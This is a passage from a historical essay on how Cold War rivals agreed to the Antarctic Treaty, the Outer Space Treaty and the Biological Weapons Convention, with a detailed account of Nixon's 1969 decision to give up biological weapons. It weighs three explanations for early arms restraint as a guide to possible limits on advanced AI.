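# Arms restraint agreed before catastrophe: the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and what they suggest for AI

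## What the three agreements banned

The United States, the Soviet Union and other states gave up certain military options in peacetime through the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The first bans all military activity in Antarctica, the second bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the third bans germ weapons everywhere. All three remain in force. States agreed to each treaty before the weapons it covered had caused the catastrophe people feared. The treaties therefore look like examples of governments acting in time, and they bear on whether states could agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence before a disaster.

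### Arms control in the Cold War

Arms control is any agreement between states, usually rivals, about which weapons they may have, how many, where they may keep them or what they may do with them. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. A state can deter by building its own forces, but arms control needs the other side's consent. *Deterrence as the MacGuffin* (2020), an article on space weapons in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, argues that a treaty can directly reduce the number, type and capability of the weapons an adversary can field, which deterrence alone cannot do. States can pursue both at once. The two superpowers signed all three treaties while threatening each other with nuclear attack, and none of the treaties took any nuclear warheads out of service.

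A state that keeps a ban while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no ban. This is why negotiators argue about verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

An early ban is a rule that states agree to before a weapon exists or has been widely used. Scholars call this "ex ante regulation". Such bans are hard to negotiate because governments don't yet know whether they would be giving up very little or a decisive advantage, and because supporters have few casualties to cite as evidence of the need for a ban.

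After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union led opposing alliances, and by the early 1950s both had nuclear weapons. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another, and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Space Arms Control*, a survey of the law on space weapons, traces research on such weapons to the same decade. In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war, and the survey places the breakthroughs in arms control after that crisis. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention fit this sequence, but the Antarctic Treaty was signed almost three years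 before the Cuban crisis, so the crisis cannot fully explain all three agreements.

### A place: Antarctica

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It entered into force on 23 June 1961, once all twelve had ratified it. *Environment* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) lists 58 parties as of January 2026. Of these, 29 do substantial research on the continent and meet regularly to take decisions about it.

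Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961) allows states to use Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon as examples. This kind of rule is usually called demilitarisation. Article V also bans the disposal of radioactive waste and all nuclear explosions, including those for civil uses such as excavation. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, by the historian Ryan Musto (2019), gives Argentina's delegation most of the credit for the inclusion of civil explosions.

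The Antarctic Treaty still allows soldiers, naval ships and military aircraft in Antarctica if they are there to support research or another peaceful purpose. It also allows peaceful uses of nuclear energy other than explosions. The treaty applies to everything south of 60 degrees south, including ice shelves, but it doesn't change rights on the high seas. Musto points out that the law of the sea permits nuclear transit there.

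Seven of the Antarctic Treaty's twelve signatories (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. Article IV neither recognises nor cancels these claims, but it forbids any state to make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Governments could therefore agree to keep weapons off the continent without first settling who owned it. They also gave one another the right to inspect any station at any time.

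### A deployment: nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October. It first needed five ratifications, according to Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty*, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official papers. The treaty had 115 parties in June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2024). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* has since recorded Uzbekistan, Latvia and Malaysia, bringing the total to 118.

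The Federation of American Scientists' *Outer Space Treaty* describes the treaty as the second of the "nonarmament" treaties, partly modelled on the Antarctic Treaty. The resemblance holds for only part of space, because one of the two rules in Article IV is much stricter than the other.

The Outer Space Treaty's strict rule covers the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may use them only for peaceful purposes and may not build military bases or fortifications there, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres. The Antarctic Treaty had already banned the same activities in Antarctica, in nearly the same words.

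The rule for Earth orbit is much narrower. Parties undertake not to place in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", according to the treaty text published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, or to station such weapons in space in any other way. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, but the Arms Control Association reports a common understanding that the phrase includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In practice, the rule banned orbital bombardment, which means placing nuclear weapons on satellites so that they can be brought down on targets on Earth. The UN General Assembly had called on all states to refrain from this in October 1963. That resolution was a declaratory ban, a public promise with no inspections or binding treaty behind it, and the 1967 treaty turned it into law.

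The Outer Space Treaty's ban left two large gaps, ballistic missiles and conventional weapons. Ballistic missiles may carry any warhead through space on the way to their targets, including a nuclear one, although the treaty bans keeping nuclear warheads on satellites. Project Ploughshares' *Arms control in outer space* calls the treaty's arms control provisions essential but minimal, since no comprehensive rule stops a state from developing, testing or deploying conventional weapons in space, or from using them against satellites. The treaty also does not prevent armed forces from using satellites to support operations on the ground.

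Governments have tried to close the second gap for decades. *Outer Space*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists General Assembly resolutions every year since 1981, a draft treaty China and Russia put forward in 2008 and revised in 2014, and a working group with a mandate until 2028. These efforts have not produced a treaty against conventional weapons in orbit. The law is still roughly what the superpowers accepted in 1967, which is a reason not to credit them with a general decision to keep space free of weapons.

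### A class of weapon: biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, again in London, Moscow and Washington, and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* records 109 signatories and a requirement of 22 ratifications for entry into force, including those of the same three depositaries. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 parties. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified.

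A biological weapon spreads a living organism, such as the anthrax bacterium, to cause disease in people, animals or crops. A toxin, such as botulinum toxin, is a poison made by a living organism. The Biological Weapons Convention covers both, including toxins that chemists make artificially. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapon.

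In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, parties promise never to develop, make, acquire or keep germs or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A small culture of anthrax for testing a vaccine is therefore lawful, but a tonne is not, because no vaccine programme could need that much. The drafters chose this test over a list of forbidden germs because biology has dual use, meaning that its peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

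Other articles require each party to destroy any stocks it holds, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the convention's entry into force. A party may not transfer such weapons to anyone or help anyone make them, and it must take the national measures needed to stop people on its territory from doing so. The convention sets up no inspectorate. Research on vaccines, treatments and protective equipment remains lawful, and parties must share biological knowledge and materials for peaceful ends.

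Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention the use of biological weapons. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Protocol left states free to make and store biological weapons, which the convention then banned. According to NTI, the parties confirmed at a 1996 review conference that they also regard use as a violation of the convention.

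### How the three acts differ

People often mention these treaties in one breath, but they required different things of the states that signed.

The Antarctic Treaty, in Musto's phrase, "froze a demilitarized continent in place". No army had to withdraw or dismantle anything, and all the signatories' weapons stayed lawful at home. The signatories gave up the option of taking weapons to Antarctica later.

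In the Outer Space Treaty, the superpowers gave up placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which nobody had done. This was a more substantial concession, since both had nuclear warheads and rockets that could put heavy objects into orbit. But they kept the warheads and rockets, along with missiles that could hit the same targets by another route.

The Biological Weapons Convention required states to destroy their existing arsenals. The United States had been producing biological weapons since the 1940s. A state could not comply by moving its stocks elsewhere, as it could under a ban on a place, or by mounting the same agent on a different vehicle, as it could under a ban on a deployment. Because the weapons already existed, the convention was an early ban only in the looser sense that nobody had used them widely.

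The type of ban also affects how clearly a government can define what is prohibited. The Antarctic Treaty applies south of 60 degrees south, which can be found on a map. Under the Outer Space Treaty, it is usually clear whether an object is in orbit, though governments can dispute borderline cases. The Biological Weapons Convention is less clear-cut, because whether a stock of bacteria has a peaceful justification depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

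The treaties also differ in how a party can leave. The Biological Weapons Convention demanded the most but has the shortest notice period. A party may leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Leaving the Outer Space Treaty takes a year. A party may choose to withdraw from the Antarctic Treaty only if an amendment approved at a review conference has failed to take effect within two years, and it must then wait two more years.

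### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why rival governments agreed to these bans. The first is that the weapons had little military utility, meaning that they added little to a state's ability to fight or deter, given the weapons it already had. Biological weapons fit this explanation best, since a government with a large nuclear arsenal may have gained almost nothing from them. The second is that governments agreed before anyone had a stake to defend, such as bases, budgets, careers or contracts that a ban would end. Antarctica is the best example. The third is that restraint brought other gains, such as calmer relations with the rival or protection for some activity that mattered more than the weapon. This best fits the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

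The explanations overlap, which makes them hard to test. A weapon of little use has few defenders, so an empty Antarctica could be evidence for either low utility or good timing. The American biological programme is stronger evidence, because the government gave it up even though it already had laboratories, production plants and staff. That counts against the idea that restraint is possible only before anyone has a stake. For weapons in orbit, it is hard to know whether states agreed to the ban because of the other gains or whether those gains only made a poor weapon easier to give up.

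The three views differ on what governments believed at the time. They disagree about how much military planners expected the weapon to add, who stood to lose from a ban and whether they could have blocked it, and what leaders thought they would get in return. The harder underlying question, and the one that matters most for AI, is whether the same governments would have signed if they had thought the weapon would give them a real advantage.

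## First explanation: the weapons were of little use (biological weapons, 1969–1972)

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His officials had spent six months studying what the weapons were for, and many of their papers are now public. The papers are good evidence on whether governments renounce weapons because they do not need them, since the officials judged how useful the weapons were before they knew what the president would decide.

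### The arsenal and its purpose

The Army's Chemical Corps ran the programme. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists its main sites: a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air testing ground at Dugway in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas that produced the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. The stock included lethal germs, crop diseases and incapacitating germs, which make people too ill to fight but usually don't kill them.

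Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of the meetings at which officials discussed the programme's future. The last was a session of the National Security Council, where the president meets his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), told the council that the stockpile was measured in pounds rather than tons. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and research and testing made up 80 per cent of the programme. Wheeler can't have been counting crop diseases, because wheat rust, a fungus, decays in storage like the other agents, and the council's staff said that replacing it alone took 16 tons a year.

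*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that the lethal stock included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the review, nevertheless said the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal germs. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, takes him to mean there was too little for a war against Soviet forces in central Europe.

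The official purpose of the weapons was deterrence. If deterrence failed, Wheeler said, they gave the United States a modest ability to retaliate. The government had renounced the first use of lethal germs but left open the first use of incapacitating and anti-crop agents if the president approved. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days.

So the arsenal was small and cheap. Closing it would save very little, which makes budget pressure an unlikely reason for the decision.

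### The review

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the review on 30 April 1969. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was worried about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and how the government presented them in public. Wampler links the request to criticism that Laird expected. The Army was using tear gas in Vietnam, and an accident with nerve gas at Dugway had embarrassed it. Another accident followed on Okinawa in July, while the review was under way. Mauroni calls the reasons for the review largely political.

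Kissinger agreed on 9 May, and Nixon approved the study later that month. *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969) told the departments to examine the threat from other countries, the circumstances in which the United States might use such weapons, and its position on arms control. It also asked about allies, law, cost and public opinion. Military utility was one question among several, and the order did not suggest an answer to it.

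Congress acted before the results were in. In August Laird accepted an amendment from Senator Thomas McIntyre, which became law in November. It cut off money for delivery systems designed specifically for chemical or biological agents. It also stopped open-air tests of lethal agents in the United States unless the Pentagon declared them vital to national security. These restrictions were going to make a usable biological arsenal harder to keep, whatever Nixon decided.

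Kissinger moved the deadline from 5 September to 5 October because the Pentagon was late with its contribution, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official documents. The Pentagon then produced two papers that contradicted each other. On 8 October Laird's office issued a report on "Chemical Warfare Programs and Biological Research Programs", a title that left out biological warfare. His office went on to recommend keeping only defensive research on germs. On 17 October Wheeler sent Laird the advice of the Joint Chiefs, who wanted vigorous research to maintain chemical and biological agents for both attack and defence, and opposed any promise not to use them first.

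### The case against the weapons

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists from outside government, had concluded over the summer that the United States should renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, passed this recommendation to Kissinger on 22 October. DuBridge agreed with it, and urged Nixon to publicize the decision widely if he took it.

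The main technical objection to biological weapons was that they work slowly. A germ needs time to multiply in the body before its victim falls ill. DuBridge told the National Security Council that this might take two weeks, and that the United States might then need another two weeks to retaliate. The enemy's population would fall ill only after a further incubation period. By then the war might be over, or nuclear weapons might already have destroyed the same cities.

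The effects were also hard to predict. Wind and weather influence where a cloud of germs goes, and people vary in how they respond, so for most germs nobody could tell a commander how many aircraft to send. A contagious disease can also spread beyond the target. When Vannoy mentioned Western Europe as a place where commanders might prefer germs to nuclear weapons, Kissinger asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe.

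The National Security Council staff added that all biological agents decay in storage, so the government had to keep replacing them. They also noted that soldiers can protect themselves against germs more easily than against chemicals. A mask is enough against most germ attacks, while chemical attacks also require bulky protective clothing. Germs would therefore do the most harm to civilians, whom American nuclear weapons already threatened. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility".

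Nerve gas acts within minutes, and an army attacked with it has to fight in masks and heavy suits. If that army can reply with gas, the attacker has to wear them too and loses much of the advantage. This gave armies a reason to keep a stock for retaliation. Retaliating with germs would have no such effect on the battlefield, because the attacking troops could carry on fighting for days before any of them fell ill.

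### The Joint Chiefs' case for keeping them

The Joint Chiefs had serious arguments for keeping the weapons. If an enemy attacked with biological weapons and the United States had none, Wheeler said, the president would have to choose between a massive conventional response and a nuclear one, which risked escalation. The arsenal cost little. Rebuilding it after closing Pine Bluff would take two or three years, and nobody could find out what the Soviet Union was producing without inspecting its factories.

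At a meeting on 30 October, Vannoy also argued that incapacitating germs might help American forces capture an island with fewer deaths. One agent in the stockpile caused, within two to four days, a high fever that lasted a week or more. He added that a strict nuclear arms control agreement might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force that it could not match. He accepted that germs added little while nuclear arsenals remained large, but warned that this might change.

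The island example persuaded few people. The United States would have had to use disease first, against an enemy with no masks and no way to retaliate, and most countries would have considered that illegal. Kissinger later remarked that the stockpiled incapacitants would kill anyone who did not have two nurses to care for them.

The argument about escalation was harder to rebut. Mauroni considers it the weak point in the usual account of the decision, since a country that can only respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons may not respond at all. A nuclear threat is hard to believe as a response to a small or doubtful outbreak. But keeping biological weapons would not have helped much, because they would still have taken weeks to work, and the National Security Council staff thought the government was unlikely to detect a secret attack or identify the attacker.

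### The meeting of 18 November and the announcement

Kissinger's briefing paper for Nixon, dated 17 November, gave four options. The United States could keep a full biological capability, keep only incapacitating germs, limit itself to research for attack and defence, or limit itself to research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it.

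The council met the next afternoon for an hour and 43 minutes and also had to discuss nerve gas, tear gas and herbicides. Wheeler began by repeating that the United States should keep its biological stockpile and its ability to produce more. DuBridge doubted that biological weapons had much value for retaliation. Wheeler then conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said that they would like a minimal programme aimed at defence. Laird, his civilian superior, later went further, saying that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them.

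Wheeler's concession is perhaps the best evidence for the first explanation. The officers who would have to fight a war had argued for the weapons on paper, but they gave way quickly once they had to choose which weapons to defend. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on chemical and biological weapons, said in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the Joint Chiefs had opposed the ban because they disliked the precedent set by giving up anything. He also recalled that Fort Detrick struggled to persuade any of the armed services to buy a biological weapon.

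A week later Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, limit itself to defensive research and dispose of its stocks. He stressed publicly that the weapons could have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. His advisers had treated the same unpredictability as a military defect. The two reasons were compatible, but nobody in the private discussions proposed giving up an effective weapon because it was too terrible.

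Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. He told the council that public relations were very important and that he wanted a positive statement. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Kissinger, on Nixon's instructions, told the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have achieved such a thing. Good publicity is the kind of gain that the third explanation emphasises, but it can't explain why Nixon gave up germ weapons and kept nerve gas, which had caused the accidents that angered the public.

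### Saving chemical weapons by giving up germs

Laird also wanted to renounce biological weapons in order to protect chemical ones. People who objected to germ warfare usually objected to gas as well, and officials encouraged this by referring to both as "CBW". Laird complained to the council that grouping them together was a trap. He had told Kissinger before the meeting that anyone could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. If the government gave up biological weapons, which it could not justify, it might find it easier to keep chemical ones.

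Nixon accepted this. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his orders, first abolished the term "CBW" and then set out separate policies. The United States would keep lethal chemical weapons to deter an attack and to retaliate. It would renounce the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals, but not of tear gas or herbicides.

The table sets these decisions beside the value that officials placed on each weapon. It includes toxins, which Nixon dealt with three months later.

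| Weapon | Value according to officials | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tear gas and herbicides | Useful every day in Vietnam | Kept, including first use |
| Lethal chemicals | Useful for deterrence and quick retaliation | Kept for retaliation |
| Incapacitating chemicals | Existing agent ineffective, research promising | Renounced first use, continued research |
| Biological weapons | Little value beside nuclear weapons | Renounced, except for defensive research |
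| Toxins | Little current value, future uncertain | Renounced, except for defensive research |

Nixon made all these decisions within a few months, on the advice of much the same people. The more useful they thought a weapon was, the more of it he kept, even when this was unpopular abroad. The National Security Council staff warned that many countries thought unrestricted use of tear gas in war violated the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on the use of chemical and biological weapons. Nixon kept tear gas anyway, because commanders said it reduced American casualties.

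Nixon and Laird chose to give up biological weapons because the armed forces would miss them least. This is true even if the decision is seen as a trade to gain political cover for chemical weapons, which would be a version of the third explanation. If it was a trade, it did not work very well. Mauroni believes that Congress never accepted the distinction between the two kinds of weapon, and that efforts to modernise the chemical arsenal suffered for years as a result.

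### The fear of a cheap weapon of mass destruction

Meselson had a different argument for stopping, which was that biological weapons were cheap. In 1963, while working for the government's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he visited Fort Detrick and saw a tall building with fake windows. An officer told him that it held a 10,000-gallon vessel for growing anthrax, and that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson reasoned that the United States benefited from keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive, because it could afford a huge nuclear arsenal and most countries could not. By developing biological weapons, often called the "poor man's atomic bomb", it would help poorer countries to threaten it.

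Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard. After Kissinger joined the government, they met by chance at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked him what to do about chemical and biological weapons. Meselson sent him papers and gave him a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to Nixon.

It's hard to know how much the argument influenced the decision. On 30 October Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before they could acquire nuclear ones, and everyone at the meeting agreed that they could. But the departments' paper for Nixon gave only three reasons against keeping lethal germs: their effects were hard to control, the United States didn't need them to deter a biological attack, and they limited its freedom to support arms control. The paper did not mention the risk that other countries would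 copy the American programme. The evidence that the argument mattered comes mostly from Meselson, in an interview he gave at 94.

His argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the weapons did not work well, because a poor country would pose no greater threat if it acquired a useless weapon. The two arguments are consistent only if biological weapons were of little use to the United States, which had better weapons, but of considerable use to countries that did not.

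### The dispute over toxins

Nixon's announcement left open whether toxins were biological weapons, which he had just renounced, or chemical weapons, which the United States could keep. Unlike a germ, a toxin does not multiply or spread from person to person, and a chemist may be able to make it without using a living organism.

Nixon ordered a new study on 31 December 1969. The existing stock was modest. Wampler cites a White House memorandum that listed 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin that causes severe food poisoning, and small research samples of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought that only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research.

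Kissinger chaired a meeting on toxins on 29 January 1970 and asked what they were good for. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, considered botulinum a poor military weapon because an enemy could immunise its soldiers against it. Shellfish poison was more promising, but nobody knew how to produce it in large quantities. Masks gave good protection against both. Since the United States had renounced the first use of chemical weapons, it could only use toxins in retaliation, against an enemy who would presumably have masks ready. Vannoy replied that the armed forces knew very little about toxins and should not close off the subject. He said toxins might prove to be the best thing the United States had.

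The meeting considered three options, and Meselson later described who supported each. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins. Laird wanted to keep those that chemists could synthesise, and Kissinger recommended the same to Nixon. The State Department wanted to renounce them all. Meselson agreed with the State Department and set out his reasons in "What Policy for Toxins?", a paper that the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates to January 1970.

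Nixon renounced all toxins, going further than both his defence secretary and his national security adviser had recommended. The White House announced his decision on 14 February.

According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that one section of Meselson's paper had decided the matter. The section dealt with the president's authority and credibility, and quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas. Kissinger added that nobody cared much about toxins anyway. This account is second-hand, but the papers from January support the last remark, since even the Joint Chiefs defended toxins mainly for their potential.

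The low military value of toxins does not fully explain why Nixon renounced them. The middle option would have sacrificed nothing militarily, and it would have preserved research that might one day have produced a useful weapon. Low value made the decision easy, but what settled it was Nixon's concern that keeping the research would make him look inconsistent. The first renunciation had made the second more likely, because any exception would now damage his reputation.

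### Useless to whom?

The main objection to this explanation is that biological weapons could kill or sicken very large numbers of people. American scientists had established this in secret trials during the 1950s and 1960s. In 1965, during sea trials code-named Shady Grove, aircraft released live bacteria near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, and the cloud drifted towards vessels carrying caged monkeys. Wampler describes other tests in which researchers released harmless substitutes for germs in the New York subway and at Washington's airport.

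The Army also tested germs on volunteers. Many were Seventh-day Adventists, whose faith forbade them to fight but let them serve in other ways, which they were willing to do. Doctors infected them with tularaemia, a disease that normally affects rabbits and other small animals, and treated them with antibiotics when they fell ill. In his Statecraft interview, Meselson said that these experiments measured the infectious dose accurately enough for the Air Force to calculate how many aircraft it would need to infect a city. As far as he knew, the Air Force still did not buy the weapon.

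*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes this explanation, saying that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of work had finally succeeded. His own officials accepted much of this. The National Security Council staff wrote that a small quantity of germs could infect hundreds of square miles. Vannoy said germs would be highly effective against civilians, and a US Information Agency official said they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building.

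Nixon's advisers may still have been right that biological weapons were of little military use to the United States. Even an extremely deadly weapon can add nothing to the options of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. But this limits what we can infer from the American decision about states in general. A government without nuclear weapons might have looked at the same test results and concluded that anthrax was the cheapest deterrent it could get.

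Even that is not quite enough, because the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, and it secretly expanded its biological programme after signing the convention. Soviet leaders evidently saw some value in biological weapons that Nixon's advisers did not. We therefore cannot infer from the size of a country's nuclear arsenal whether its officials will think biological weapons are useful. The detailed evidence that officials thought they were of little use comes from only one superpower, the United States.

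### From Nixon's decision to the convention

Britain had already proposed a treaty on 10 July 1969, when its delegation to the disarmament committee in Geneva presented a draft. It would ban the development, production, stockpiling and use of biological weapons "in any circumstances" and require states to destroy their stocks. Bodies acting for the United Nations would investigate complaints, but the draft did not provide for routine inspections.

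The proposal had few supporters at first. Ronald Spiers, a senior State Department official, told the October meeting that this was mainly because it separated biological weapons from chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both together, and had its own proposal before the UN General Assembly that autumn. Soviet diplomats argued that a ban on germs alone might seem to make gas more acceptable. The United States worried that a combined ban would force it to give up the nerve gas that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep.

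Nixon's decision removed the American obstacle to the British draft. Kissinger had told him that, of the four options, only defensive research would allow the United States to support it. Richard Pedersen of the State Department saw a further advantage in giving up the weapons unilaterally, since the United States could then support a treaty and treat any restraint by the Soviet Union or other countries as a bonus.

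Because biological weapons were of little use, they were easy to give up, and a treaty without inspections was tolerable. Vannoy had warned that the United States could not detect biological weapons production without on-site inspections. For a weapon that mattered to the military balance, this would probably have ruled out a treaty. But the United States was going to give up its biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did, so Soviet cheating would leave it no worse off than having no treaty. Nixon said in his announcement that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who ignored such restraints.

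The two sides remained divided for more than a year. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft in Geneva that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The superpowers worked out a common text and submitted identical drafts on 5 August. The General Assembly endorsed the convention in December, and it opened for signature the following April. In Article IX, the Soviet Union got a promise that the parties would keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Those talks lasted until the early 1990s. The common text dropped the British draft's ban on use, and states would now take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

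Why Moscow changed its mind is much less clear than why Washington did. The American papers do not help much, since Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, planned to tell the council in November 1969 that the United States knew very little about Soviet capabilities and intentions. One possibility is that Soviet leaders also thought germ weapons were of little use and later changed their minds, or that different parts of the government disagreed. Another is that they wanted better relations with the United States, with which they were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles, and saw little risk in signing a treaty that nobody could check. The secret programme makes the second possibility more plausible, though it does not rule out the first. Wampler adds that Soviet officials suspected the United States had never given up its biological weapons, which might explain why they continued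 their own programme but not why they signed the treaty.

For the United States, the convention mostly put into law what it had already decided to do. The longest dispute was over tear gas and herbicides. In November 1969 Nixon had also promised to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but never ratified. He insisted that it did not cover them. Senators on the foreign relations committee disagreed, and the Senate did not approve the protocol until December 1974, after President Gerald Ford had agreed to restrict the use of both in war. It approved the Biological Weapons Convention on the same day.

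## Second explanation: nobody yet had a stake to defend (Antarctica, 1959)

The second explanation holds that rivals can agree most easily before they have military programmes to defend. Antarctica had almost none in 1959, and no country kept missiles, a weapons range or a combat force there. By contrast, when Nixon closed the American germ warfare programme, he overruled officers who had laboratories, a factory and a budget to defend.

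Once a state has built a base, careers and military plans depend on it, and a rival may build another in response. A ban then requires one side to dismantle its base first and trust the other to follow. If nobody has built anything, each state only has to stay out. Nobody yet knows which side would gain more from a contest, so neither has a lead to protect. Time magazine made part of this argument in December 1959, when it reported that the absence of military bases had made Antarctica simpler to demilitarise.

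But states did have territorial stakes in Antarctica, and these had already sunk one attempt at an agreement.

### Seven claims and a scientific truce

Of the seven countries with claims, Argentina, Britain and Chile were the most at odds, because all three claimed the peninsula that reaches towards South America. As Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* noted when the treaty conference opened, the British called it Graham Land, the Chileans O'Higgins Land and the Argentines San Martín Land. Their forces had already confronted one another there. Australia claimed the most land, 42 per cent of the continent according to Griffiths's *A miracle of politics and science* (2009).

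The United States recognised none of these claims and made none itself. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) traces this policy to 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that discovering a territory gave no right to it unless people then settled there. But from 1934 the government reserved whatever rights American explorers might have earned, and for about two decades it secretly considered a claim of its own. In 1938 Secretary of State Cordell Hull advised the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth to claim land for the United States as a private citizen, but refused to put the advice in writing. In 1946 the US Navy sent 4,000 people south, partly to extend what an official directive called "potential sovereignty". The Soviet Union, which did not recognise the seven claims either, announced a renewed interest in the continent in 1950.

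The International Geophysical Year interrupted this contest. For 18 months in 1957 and 1958, scientists from more than sixty countries carried out joint research on the Earth and its surroundings. Twelve of those countries worked in Antarctica, and the same twelve later signed the treaty. Both superpowers built stations there, on the understanding that the work had no political meaning. The Soviet Union put one at the Pole of Inaccessibility, the hardest point on the continent to reach, and three of its four active stations stood on land that Australia claimed.

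The truce showed that rivals could work side by side without settling who owned the land. But it was due to end with the research programme in December 1958, and American officials worried about what the Soviet Union would do with its stations afterwards.

### Washington decides against a claim

In June 1957 the National Security Council still planned to announce an American claim once the Geophysical Year was no longer an obstacle. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, complained about what the policy would cost his department, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). A 1959 policy paper quoted by Muntean also complained that the Pentagon was committing men and money to programmes that were not mainly of interest to defence. The defence department had the most invested in Antarctica, but it saw the continent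 partly as a burden.

The US Navy already had the beginnings of a stake in Antarctica. On 10 January 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, told diplomats that his service was spending a great deal at McMurdo, in the sector that New Zealand claimed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records his fear that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot". He suggested that Australia, New Zealand and the United States assert their claims jointly. The Navy had spent money there and wanted title to the land to protect its investment.

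Robert Murphy, a senior diplomat, warned at the same meeting that time was short. He said the Soviet Union might previously have lacked the means to be active in Antarctica but probably no longer did.

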